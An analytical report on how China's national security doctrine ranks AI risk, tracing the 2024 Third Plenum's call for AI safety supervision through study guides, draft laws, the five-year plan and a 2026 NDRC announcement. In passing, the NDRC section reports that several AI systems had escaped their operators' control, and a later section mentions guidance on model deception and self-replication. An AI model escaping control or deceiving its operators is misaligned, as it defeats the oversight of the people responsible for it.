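# Coordinating Development and Security: How China's National Security Doctrine Ranks AI Risk

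## Background: the doctrine, its vocabulary and the weight of Chinese policy documents

The holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观) is the doctrine the Chinese Communist Party uses to plan for threats of every kind, from war and subversion to bank failures and poor harvests. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, announced it in 2014, and officials have since brought artificial intelligence under it. A companion principle, coordinating development and security (统筹发展和安全), requires officials to plan growth and risk control together. An AI system that could kill a great many people is therefore one of many concerns, alongside the Party's hold on power and China's technological rise.

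In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control over advanced systems. This includes the risk from a pathogen designed with a model's help, if it could kill on a mass scale. Fraud, leaked data, lost jobs and banned political speech do not count, however seriously the authorities take them. The distinction is necessary because "AI risk" in an official Chinese document can mean any of these.

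### One word for safety and security

Part of the difficulty is the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, the absence of accidental harm, and security, protection against deliberate harm. China's government had to choose between the two repeatedly when it put its doctrine into English for a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), released on 12 May 2025. Foreign Languages Press' *China's National Security in the New Era* sets the Chinese beside the official English. The translators rendered the *anquan* of the grain supply as "food security" and that of what people eat and take as medicine as "food and drug safety". They used both words for biology, nuclear power and AI, so 人工智能安全 became "AI safety and security".

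Other translators have made a different choice. Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), the state news agency's account of a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, uses the same Chinese phrase. *Politburo meeting* (2021), an English translation of that account by the newsletter Neican, renders the phrase as "artificial intelligence security". Translations of even the doctrine's most basic term vary. The *anquan* of the people is "the people's security" in the official English version of a 2021 Party resolution and "the people's safety" in the white paper.

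None of these translations is wrong, but each can suggest a meaning that the Chinese doesn't support. Readers may take "AI safety" to mean research on keeping powerful systems under human control, and "AI security" to mean protection against hackers and spies. The intended meaning has to be inferred from context. In the white paper, the phrase shares a heading with cybersecurity and data security, and the text beneath it covers regulation, assessment, personnel and infrastructure. That scope is wide enough to include catastrophic risk, but the text doesn't single it out. A change in the official English from "security" to "safety and security" is also weak evidence of a change in policy when the Chinese word hasn't changed.

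### The holistic national security concept

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. The Party's Central Committee had decided to create the Commission the previous November. Xi said the decision was needed because foreseeable and unforeseeable risks had multiplied and the existing security machinery could not cope with them. He wanted one strong platform under central leadership. Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025) reprints his explanation for the university's Party study groups.

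Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes the Commission as "opaque even by Beijing's standards", with a membership that probably includes about half the Politburo and most of the Central Military Commission, and with local counterparts down to county level. Subjects that come before the Commission reach China's most senior leaders. According to the State Council's readout, Xi attended its May 2023 meeting with three deputies, all members of the Politburo's Standing Committee: Premier Li Qiang, Zhao Leji and Cai Qi.

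A 2022 Chinese text quotes the doctrine's set formula as worded in April 2014. CSIS, a Washington research institute, publishes the text with an English translation. In the formula, people's security is the purpose (宗旨), political security the root (根本) and economic security the foundation (基础). Military, cultural and social security are the guarantee, and the promotion of international security is the support.

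Eleven years later the white paper keeps that order and lists technology among the guarantees, between military and cultural security. This addition already appears in China Daily's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2021), the official English version of the Party's resolution on its own history. A shorter version in the white paper's preface omits economic security and puts national interests third, as the criterion (准则) of security work. This difference is weak evidence about priorities, because the preface immediately adds that security should serve high-quality development. Political security is second in both versions.

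Although security comes second in the formula, it is not secondary in practice. One section of the white paper is headed "Taking Political Security as the Primary Goal" in the Foreign Languages Press edition. It defines political security as, at its core, the security of state power and the political system. For China, this means above all keeping the Communist Party in its leading and governing position and preserving the socialist system. The white paper calls political security the lifeline of national security. It also instructs officials to stop nonpolitical risks from turning into political ones, and to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security. For a Chinese official, an industrial accident or a failing bank is therefore a possible threat to the Party's authority as well as a source of direct damage.

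The doctrine calls people's security its purpose but puts political security first. Study notes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences give Xi's explanation that people's security has the central position and political security is its fundamental guarantee. The white paper adds the premise that the Party, the people and the country form "an inseparable whole", which, if accepted, rules out any conflict between the two by definition. But the doctrine has no procedure for a case in which the people's safety does conflict with the Party's position, such as a dangerous failure that officials would rather not publicise. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, takes a sceptical view and places the primacy of regime security at the heart of the concept.

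The white paper contains another rule of priority that may matter more for AI than the formula does. Officials must manage all risks but give priority to systemic ones that could "delay or derail" national rejuvenation, the Party's name for China's return to wealth and power. An AI catastrophe would surely qualify if leaders believed in it, and so would a foreign chip embargo or a wave of unrest. The rule ranks risks by their effect on rejuvenation, so possible deaths count only to the extent that they would affect it.

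### How the list of fields grew, and when AI joined it

The number of fields that count as national security grew from 11 when the doctrine was launched to 20 ten years later, according to *全球安全倡议*, an article on China's Global Security Initiative by Peking University professor Yu Tiejun (于铁军, 2024). Xi's original list, quoted in English in the glossary of the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), included political, military, cultural, ecological, resource and nuclear security. It also included science and technology and information, but not AI. China's legislature then set tasks for 11 fields in the National Security Law (*中华人民共和国国家安全法*, National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2015).

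By November 2021 the number of security fields had reached 16. The Party's resolution on its history lists cyberspace, overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology alongside the older fields, but still not AI. The list ends with "among others", so the omission proves little. China Daily printed that text on 17 November. The next day the Politburo met to consider the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025, and the Xinhua readout calls for faster improvement in the capacity to govern biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. The Party's leadership had therefore named AI as a security field in an official text by 18 November 2021 at the latest.

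A Party study guide of April 2022 still treated AI as part of technological security, in a passage on early-warning systems and new legislation that also covers gene editing, drones and service robots. In May 2023 the Commission itself called for better "security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", according to the State Council readout, but this was a smaller step than adding AI to the doctrine's standing list. The longer list appears to have been settled by 2024, judging by Yu's total of 20. The white paper of May 2025 gives it in full, and the four additions since the 2021 resolution are finance, food, AI and data.

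AI is nineteenth of the 20, just before data, but its position is weak evidence of its priority. The order seems to reflect how closely the fields are related and how old they are. Finance is next to the economy, food is among the older material concerns, and the newest technical fields come last. Only the first place, held by politics, matches a ranking that the white paper states elsewhere. The white paper is fairly general about AI itself. It calls the technology double-edged and says that its risks are hard to predict and that it could reshape the international security landscape. The passage on emerging fields adds that innovation has moved faster than governance, and it mentions challenges for security, social governance and ethics, but it describes no scenario of mass death or lost control.

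### From precondition to planning principle

The Party paired growth with order before Xi took power. The 2021 resolution traces the pairing to the start of reform and opening up in the late 1970s, and says the Party has tried to balance reform, development and stability ever since. According to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, earlier leaders treated security as a precondition of development, while under Xi the two constitute each other.

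Chinese doctrine still treats security as a precondition of development, but it now also holds that security depends on development. Xi called national security and social stability the precondition (前提) of reform and development in November 2013. *Ideological Security as National Security* (Tang 2019), by a scholar at the Central Party School, describes security as a prerequisite of orderly development, and the 2025 white paper uses the word 前提 again. The white paper also says 不发展是最大的不安全, roughly "not developing is the greatest insecurity", which the official English softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity".

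If falling behind is itself a security failure, as the second claim holds, then a rule that slows Chinese AI developers harms security as well as growth, and an official can oppose it on security grounds. The white paper discusses AI twice, once as a field to guard and once as one of the technologies in which China must advance to become self-reliant.

The other change was institutional, as a maxim about the value of order became a heading under which ministries receive tasks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, lists the steps in a 2024 article, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观* (CSIS). In October 2020 a plenum of the Central Committee wrote the coordination of development and security into the guiding thought of the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025. That December Xi made it one of ten requirements for national security work. The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年（2021－2025年）规划和2035年远景目标纲要*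 then put the principle in the title of Part 15, which has chapters on national security, economic security, public safety and social stability.

The wording has continued to change since then. The Politburo spoke of a "dynamic balance" in 2021 and the Commission of "deep integration" in 2023. The principle also guides the 15th Five-Year Plan. Chen Xiangyang, a researcher at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, argues in an article summarised by China Policy that promoting the principle in the plan should correct officials' habit of putting development first. He has an institutional interest in saying so, but he is also admitting that the habit exists.

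The principle has no rule for trade-offs. In the white paper, development is the "primary task" and national security the "top priority"; the Chinese terms, 第一要务 and 头等大事, both amount to "number one". The nearest thing to a limit is an instruction to define security boundaries and hold a security bottom line (安全底线), which would let officials push growth only as far as that line. How far they could push AI development would then depend on where the line is, which the instruction doesn't specify.

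### What each kind of document can compel

The texts quoted so far differ greatly in political and legal force. A speech by Xi can redirect a ministry without creating any legal duty, while regulators can use a ministerial rule to take a product off the market. The table lists the main types of text.

| Document | Who issues it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | The Central Committee | Party members and bodies must carry it out, under Party discipline. Courts do not apply it to companies. |
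| Five-year plan | The Party proposes; the government drafts; the National People's Congress approves | Ministries and local governments must pursue its tasks. It places few direct duties on firms. |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone must obey; agencies and courts can punish breaches. |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries, or a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Firms in the regulator's field must comply. Heavy penalties need a basis in higher law. |
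| National standard | The state standards authorities | Firms must meet a mandatory standard. A recommended one binds only if a law, rule or contract invokes it. |
| Guidance framework | A regulator or an expert committee | Nothing on its own. It shows what later rules may contain. |
| Leader's speech | Xi or another senior leader | No legal duty, but officials treat it as an instruction and must study it. |
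| Signed article | A minister, official or scholar | Nothing. It shows the position of the author and perhaps of the author's institution. |

Chinese policy documents rank differently by political weight than by legal force. A Party resolution politically outranks any ministry, but no inspector can fine a company for breaching it. Usually the Party sets a policy, a plan assigns the work, and laws and rules make it binding. The national security concept moved from announcement to law quickly. Xi announced it in April 2014, and on 1 July 2015 the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed a National Security Law of 84 articles, in place of a 1993 law that had dealt mainly with counter-espionage. For AI, it therefore matters whether a concern raised in a speech has become a rule, and how much of the original concern the rule covers.

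White papers don't appear in the table because they contain no instructions. The 2025 white paper is valuable as a source of agreed wording, since the central government issued it in its own name. The April 2022 study guide is closer to an instruction. *CPC book lauds holistic view of national security* (Mo, 2022) reports that the Party's Publicity Department and the Commission compiled the guide, which has 11 chapters, and the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* describes it as a 150-page manual for Party committees nationwide. An official who has to decide what coordination means in day-to-day work is more likely to have this book to hand than a resolution.

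Signed articles need the most careful reading. Chen Yixin usually publishes one around 15 April, National Security Education Day, and Greitens notes that his 2024 commentary repeated the primacy of political security and the Party's absolute leadership over security work. The commentary creates no rules, but Chen runs the ministry that pursues spies and subversion, so it is good evidence of how that ministry sees its job, though much weaker evidence of what the CAC will require of a model developer.

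Insiders also judge an issue's rank by whether it has its own chapter in a document and how early it appears. This method has limits, because the reader may have a stake in the result. In *What Is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase Leverage the New Security*, Chen Xiangyang argues partly from the structure of the 2022 Party Congress report that security had gained a new standing in the Party's work. He directs a research centre funded and staffed by the Ministry of State Security. Structure is a better guide when it agrees with firmer evidence, such as a budget, a deadline or a penalty. The Third Plenum Resolution of July 2024, which called for an AI safety supervision system, belongs in the table's first row because it can oblige the bureaucracy to build such a system but cannot make a company delay a model.

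## The 2024 Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision, and what has followed

A plenum is a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, held once or twice a year. The committee had 205 voting members in July 2024, according to The Diplomat's *Having It Both Ways* (2024). The third plenum of each five-year term usually deals with economic reform, as China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* explains, and the most famous one began reform and opening up in 1978. The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 18 July. Three days later the Party published its Resolution, which runs to some 50 pages and lists 300 reforms for officials to achieve by 2029. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes it as abstract and aspirational, which seems fair, since most of the 300 items take up a clause or a sentence and few name an agency or a budget.

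The resolution carries Xi's personal authority. He chaired the drafting group, with three other Politburo Standing Committee members as deputies, according to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, a client note from the consultancy Hutong Research dated 22 July 2024. Premier Li Qiang, whose ministries would have to carry out much of the programme, wasn't in the group.

### The clause and its neighbours

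The call for AI safety supervision is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the official English translation, by the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature, China will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". On the day of publication, BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated it as an "AI security supervision system", since *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, translates it more literally in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

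AI comes up four times in the Resolution, and the drafters put each mention in a different policy field.

| Mention | Where it stands | What the Party promises | What surrounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an industry | The section on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth led by advanced technology | Better policy and governance for strategic industries | Aerospace, new energy, biomedicine, quantum technology |
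| AI abroad | The passage on Belt and Road cooperation in science and technology | More multilateral platforms | Green development, taxation, disaster mitigation |
| Generative AI | Chapter X, on culture, paragraph 40 | Improved mechanisms for "developing and managing" it | Online content, public opinion, protection of minors |
| AI safety | Chapter XIII, on national security, paragraph 51 | New oversight systems | Disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

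Paragraph 51 deals with "public security governance", which the official English text makes clear means emergency management more than policing. Policing comes in the next paragraph. Paragraph 51 begins with command systems for major emergencies and with disaster relief, then covers workplace safety, responsibility for food and drugs, and monitoring and early warning for biological hazards. Its final sentence is half about strengthening cybersecurity and half about AI.

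The plenum's decision places generative AI under culture, in Chapter X. The chapter opens with the responsibility system for ideological work, and its paragraph 40 covers internet management. The clause on generative AI directly follows one on managing media communication and online public opinion together. The next paragraph is about telling China's story to foreigners.

Sheehan concludes from the position of the safety clause that the Party has in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He says "with confidence" that the clause isn't about the content chatbots produce, since the drafters dealt with that elsewhere. The Party's choice of verbs gives his reading some support. The Party promises to "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI, for which the CAC had issued binding rules a year earlier, but to "institute"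 (建立) supervision of AI safety. Chinese drafters generally use the second verb for something that doesn't exist yet. They would have had no reason to call for a supervision system if they thought the content rules already were one.

Little more can be inferred from the placement. Paragraph 51 also covers lesser hazards, such as fatal factory accidents and tainted milk powder. The AI clause names no hazard, and the nearest item in the same sentence is cybersecurity, so an official could read it as a call to protect models from hackers. The grouping also predates ChatGPT, since the Politburo readout of November 2021 already listed AI with biosecurity and cybersecurity. The drafters may therefore have grouped AI with some of these risks out of habit, rather than from a fresh judgement that it is as dangerous as a pathogen.

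### How the study guides explained it

The Party publishes study guides soon after a plenum's text, and officials learn from them what the text's phrases are supposed to mean. At least two kinds of guide cover this Resolution, and they differ in authority.

The official study materials carry more weight, because Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited them, according to Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from October 2024, Ng (2024) reports that the section on AI calls for forward-looking prevention and for minimizing risks. It treats AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, together with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It also refers favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. This is better evidence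 than the position of the clause, because the Party's own explanation repeats the grouping. The foreign examples also point to regulation of the technology itself, particularly the summits, which dealt with frontier systems.

The most quoted sentence in the debate also comes from a guide for cadres. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) describes a guide, presumably the same one, that Xi "is said to have personally edited". The guide says China should "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. Taken alone, this is a striking instruction to print under the general secretary's name, because the Party also teaches that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. It puts safety ahead of growth where the two conflict. But it does not specify how much growth officials should give up, or for which risks, and "safety" may again be *anquan* in its broad sense.

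Xi's editorship shows that the leadership stands behind the book, and a cadre who contradicted it in public would be taking a risk. It is weaker evidence that Xi chose this sentence or thought about it for long, because a guide to 300 reforms has many contributors, and the ministries and experts with an interest in each topic probably supplied much of the wording. A study guide also creates no duty for companies, regardless of who edits it.

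The second kind is more practical. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* translates parts of a question-and-answer book compiled by two publishing houses, one under the Party's Publicity Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The answer on new productive forces presents AI as one of the technologies driving an industrial revolution, and warns local governments not to rush in all at once and create bubbles. It covers growth, self-reliance and avoiding wasted investment, but does not mention dangerous models.

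Sheehan also found mixed signals in the Party's commentary in the weeks after the plenum. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not spell out the dangers that Western researchers associate with frontier AI. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer. Its author called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The op-ed's wording was clearer, but a newspaper article carries less authority than a leadership-edited guide.

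### Two first readings

Within days of publication, outside analysts had drawn opposite conclusions from the plenum document. In a thread quoted by Bit Wise, Sheehan called it "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top leaders and that they meant to act on it. The Economist went further, describing the clause on AI safety supervision as Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes the "doomers" seriously and saying it might lead to new restrictions on AI research. By late August, Sheehan still thought the leadership planned to act, but wrote that it remained unclear which risks it had in mind and what it would do about them.

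Hutong Research told its clients that Beijing "continues to view AI governance from a content-centric lens". It argued that Chinese regulators reach for the tools they know, because China began regulating online content early and has built an elaborate system for it. It also argued that they can picture the harm from online content more easily, because the Party has long experience of what uncontrolled public speech can do and none of a rogue AI system. The rules issued up to then had focused on applications and the content they showed the public.

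Hutong's passage on AI is a weak reading of the Resolution, since it relies on the generative AI clause in the culture chapter and leaves out the AI clause in paragraph 51. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, also conflated the two some weeks later when it presented the supervision system as a step towards better management of generative AI. Hutong's argument is much stronger as a forecast of how the bureaucracy would behave. The leadership can put a clause under disaster prevention, but an agency has to carry it out, and the CAC was the agency with the staff, the filing system and the legal powers.

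The first account of the plenum from that agency fits the forecast fairly well. On 12 August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave Xinhua an interview on what the Resolution meant for cyberspace, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. He began with stronger domestic models and computing power, then turned to guiding applications in various industries, and only after that to the safety bottom line, which he proposed to hold through standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuse he wanted to prevent was leaking personal information, fabricating information and infringing intellectual property. Emergency response is a term from paragraph 51, but none of his examples involves a threat to life. The interview was about cyberspace governance, so he may have kept to his own field. Still, his list is a reason to treat Sheehan's "with confidence" with some caution,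 because the regulator best placed to build the system included false information among the problems AI supervision should address.

### From a clause to a five-year plan

A month later a standards committee under the CAC published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which does name loss of control. Sheehan had written in August 2024 that creating a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal than giving existing laboratories new powers. Beijing's city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance on 3 September, two months after Shanghai had founded a similar laboratory. A national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, followed in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name translates more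 literally as the AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development before safety. By Sheehan's test, its creation is a meaningful signal, but a weaker one than a new regulator with its own powers would have been.

Academic economists, meanwhile, interpreted the clause in a way that officials in charge of growth could accept. Zhang and Li (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, published *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* in a university journal's series on studying the plenum. They call the system an inevitable response to AI's risks and, in the same sentence, an opening move that will clear away institutional constraints and release new economic growth. Clear rules can help an industry, but anyone who justifies supervision by the growth it will release has a weak argument for keeping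 a particular safeguard that turns out to slow growth.

Xi returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The account translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is mostly about achieving superiority in AI, improving domestic chips and software, and using AI to speed up science. Xi also called for new laws and regulations and for a system of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China counted this among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far, and noticeably more specific than the plenum's clause. It was a limited advance on the Resolution, which had named only a system. Xi named functions that ministries can build, but he still did not say which risks they should monitor.

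Within two years of the plenum, the supervision system moved from Party policy into a state plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, in the same wording. The previous plan only briefly mentioned speeding up innovation in AI safety technology. The new one addresses safety and governance in several sections and in surprising detail, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Much of this consolidates existing measures, such as algorithm registration and security assessments. The plan's newer element is risk management over the full life cycle of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as Xi had put it.

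### The law that hasn't come

Progress towards a law has been slower. The government announced plans for a general AI law in June 2023, before the plenum, and scholars quickly offered drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that August, translated into English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, led a second group that wrote its own draft. Ng reports that both drafts contained provisions relevant to frontier safety. Both set special requirements for systems above a certain size and partly exempted open-source AI. That combination would matter a great deal in China, where several leading developers release their models openly, but neither draft had any official standing.

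By 2024 most legal scholars wanted an AI law soon, but they still disagreed about its purpose. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a forum in Beihang University's journal, the editors note that the law's goals, structure and specific rules all remained in dispute. The first contribution defines the law's core aim as giving equal weight to safety and development (安全与发展并重), on the ground that the two form a dialectical unity. That aim is easy to accept, but like the official principle, it doesn't specify what a regulator should do when a developer's model fails a test.

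The legislature was already losing interest in a national AI law. Ng describes a speech in which a senior National People's Congress official suggested a preference for flexible use of existing rules and local trials over immediate national legislation. China Media Project calls this the "small incisions" (小切口法) approach, which uses narrow standards and guidelines that regulators can change quickly instead of one broad, European-style statute. The State Council's 2024 legislative plan still listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced that entry with a reference to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

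Choosing narrow rules over a general law does not necessarily mean a retreat from safety. Narrow rules can be strict, and a general law passed in 2024 would have fixed obligations for a technology that has since changed enormously. But a statute could give one agency a clear mandate over dangerous capabilities, backed by heavy penalties. Without one, several parts of the state compete to lead AI governance, as Sheehan noted in 2024, and the minister of state security has since proposed a supervision platform too.

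In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, the country's main statute on network security, to add an article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state supports basic research, key algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. The state is also to improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. The article uses the plenum's word for supervision, *jianguan* (监管), so it can reasonably count as the first provision in national law to take up the Resolution's call.

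The article is a small step, because it covers only what the state will do. It doesn't require developers to test, report or hold back anything, so a company can't breach it. Its practical value is that ministries can cite it when they write more detailed rules. It also follows the doctrine's pairing of development and security, opening and closing with support for the industry and placing supervision in between.

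### The planning ministry's announcement

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, China's economic planning ministry, said it was speeding up the more detailed rules. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told a briefing that legislation would cover the development and use of AI models, from data to computing power. These details appear in two foreign reports, one from the South Korean broadcaster SBS News and the other, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới.

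The demanding part of Wang's programme is its safety standards and ethical guidance for the whole life cycle of a system, from development to operation. Developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Disclosure is the most interesting item because regulators everywhere depend on companies to learn what went wrong inside them, and a disclosure rule with penalties would expose failures that a firm might prefer to hide. The two reports don't say what would count as an incident, whether the public or only the authorities would hear of it, or what would happen to a firm that kept silent.

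The part that accommodates companies is at least as long. Companies would get transition periods and detailed guidance to lighten their burden. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out products under supervision with some relief from the ordinary rules, would open sector by sector to leave more room for trial and error. The ministry would review the rules regularly and amend outdated ones. It would also continue to encourage open AI development through 2030, monitor the effect on employment, and provide a safety net for workers who lose out. Sandboxes are a sensible way to learn about chatbots in banks or clinics, but they suit catastrophic risk badly because they depend on errors staying small enough to correct.

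Báo Mới describes the plan as one of the fullest sets of guidelines yet for preventing loss of control over increasingly powerful systems. SBS News cites Bloomberg's analysis that Beijing is looking for a balance, aware that AI could escape control or be used in cyberattacks. These are the journalists' interpretations. Neither report attributes a remark about loss of control to Wang, whose reported words concern jobs and, in general terms, risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The view that the announcement was about catastrophe is an inference from its timing. It is plausible because Washington and Beijing had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and several systems had recently escaped their operators' control.

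The NDRC's job is to plan growth, so an official from its high-technology department has reason to present regulation as something industry can bear. The ministry also can't pass a statute, and in Chinese official usage "legislation" (立法) includes administrative regulations and departmental rules. Wang's promise to speed up legislation therefore doesn't commit anyone to reviving the general AI law.

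### What binds companies now

Most of the binding rules for Chinese AI developers predate the plenum. They are the CAC's regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, which require companies to register their algorithms and assess their own safety. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. According to Ng, the registration and self-assessment requirements have so far served social stability and data security.

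She also points out that if regulators came to worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, they could ask developers to test for that in the self-assessments they already submit, without waiting for a new law. The technical document that guided these assessments in 2024 advised providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them. The May 2024 first draft of the national standard meant to replace it left these long-term risks out.

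As of November 2026, the life-cycle standards, incident disclosure and sandboxes had been announced but not put in place. Ministries must work on the monitoring and emergency systems in the five-year plan, but companies have nothing to comply with yet. Officials have until 2029 to turn these measures into the system the Resolution called for. They could meet that deadline with a full set of life-cycle standards without requiring any tests for mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, because the Resolution's twelve characters on AI safety supervision mention neither.

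## The official case: development and security support each other

Chinese leaders hold that growth and security depend on each other, so a government that plans well can have more of both. They therefore deny that they must choose between advancing AI quickly and keeping it safe. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest recent statement of this view in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Chen (2026) writes that neither security nor development can last without the other. He credits Xi with comparing the two to the wings of one body and with calling each of them a 硬道理, roughly a "hard truth". Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms from the late 1970s, used that phrase for development alone.

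### The argument in steps

The case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Security takes money, industry and technology, which only a developing economy can supply.
2. Development takes stable conditions, such as secure supplies, public order, protection from theft and sabotage, and products that people trust.
3. A country without its own advanced technology is insecure, because foreign suppliers can cut it off.
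4. Officials who plan growth and security together can find measures that serve both, so neither goal has to suffer for the other.

Conclusion: officials should give the two goals equal weight and plan them as a single task.

Growth and security can need each other and still conflict, just as a company needs both sales and research but has to divide its budget between them. Only the premise about joint planning implies that a trade-off need not exist. Chen words it cautiously, saying officials should strive to plan the two together, deploy them together and have each promote the other. The official case therefore requires only that clashes be mostly avoidable, which is more reasonable than claiming they never happen but still needs evidence.

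### Development as a source of security

The topic of the Politburo's April 2025 study session was strengthening both the development and supervision of AI, though Xi spoke mostly about development. He called for domestic chips and software to give China an AI system that is, in CSET's translation, "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). "Controllable" here means that China could build and run AI even if foreigners stopped selling it the parts. The means he listed were tax policy, government procurement, finance, intellectual property and AI education at every stage of schooling.

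Xi also wanted AI policy "strongly oriented toward applications". A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of outside specialists, connects this emphasis with how Beijing acted after ChatGPT appeared. It worked to widen access to computing power and data rather than put its key resources behind a few chosen companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. If that reading is right, it supports the official case, because spreading existing tools through factories and clinics raises output and carries far less catastrophic risk than a race to build the most advanced AI.

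The 15th Five-Year Plan makes that defence harder to sustain, because it adds frontier AI to a programme that is still mostly about diffusion. The plan began with the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), which a plenum adopted on 23 October 2025. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the full outline on 12 March 2026, and that it pledges "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields. According to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the state will study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, encourage work on AI agents and swarm intelligence, and explore "pathways towards general AI".

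The same plan also calls for officials to use AI directly for security, in disaster relief, workplace safety, public security and cyberspace management, and to improve monitoring and early warning. Chen similarly plans for AI to drive the next generation of his ministry's technical systems. In the scholarly literature, Zhu Qichao's *AI Empowerment of National Security* argues that AI lets a security system predict threats instead of reacting to them, because AI can combine streams of data that no human staff could read in time.

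Zhu is more open than the ministers about the drawbacks. He notes that protecting power grids and other infrastructure with autonomous software makes them harder to attack, but also makes them depend on systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain. He also warns that groups of interacting AI agents may behave in ways nobody can predict. He proposes balancing better performance with controllability through methods such as explainable AI and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program does what its designers specified. Those methods are still far from certifying a large language model, so here the harmony between development and security depends on research that hasn't yet succeeded.

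Chen Xiangyang, the researcher at a think tank tied to Chen Yixin's ministry, extends the argument to the armed forces. According to China Policy's summary, he describes new productive forces and new combat forces as two sides of the same coin. That is a fair description of a technology with both civilian and military uses, but it shows only that AI development adds to national power. Whether AI development also makes people safer depends on what other countries build in response and whether the systems work as intended.

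### Dependence as insecurity

The official case gets much of its force from the premise about foreign technology, which makes slow innovation a security problem. CSIS's summary of Chen's 2024 article, translated as *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, already lists greater technological self-reliance among the ways to strengthen national security. By 2026 Chen was blunter. He describes the great powers' contest over technology as having reached the stage of close-quarters combat, and points to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as a sign of how it will change war.

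In the full Chinese text of the *Qiushi* article, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology (2026) reprinted for its study groups, Chen lists six struggles that state security must wage, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade. He puts AI development under the struggle against blockade. He says China must advance AI research, industry and applications, and master the "stranglehold" technologies that it cannot obtain by asking, buying or begging.

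The words about research, industry and applications come almost exactly from Xi's speech to the Politburo a year earlier. In the same sentence, Xi also called for better supervision of AI. Chen instead continues with core technologies, then adds a clause on assessing and preventing the latent risks of frontier technology, followed by measures against foreign theft. His omission of supervision may not mean much, since the article is about external threats. Still, China's intelligence minister has classified promoting an industry as a security operation, which applies the premise about dependence.

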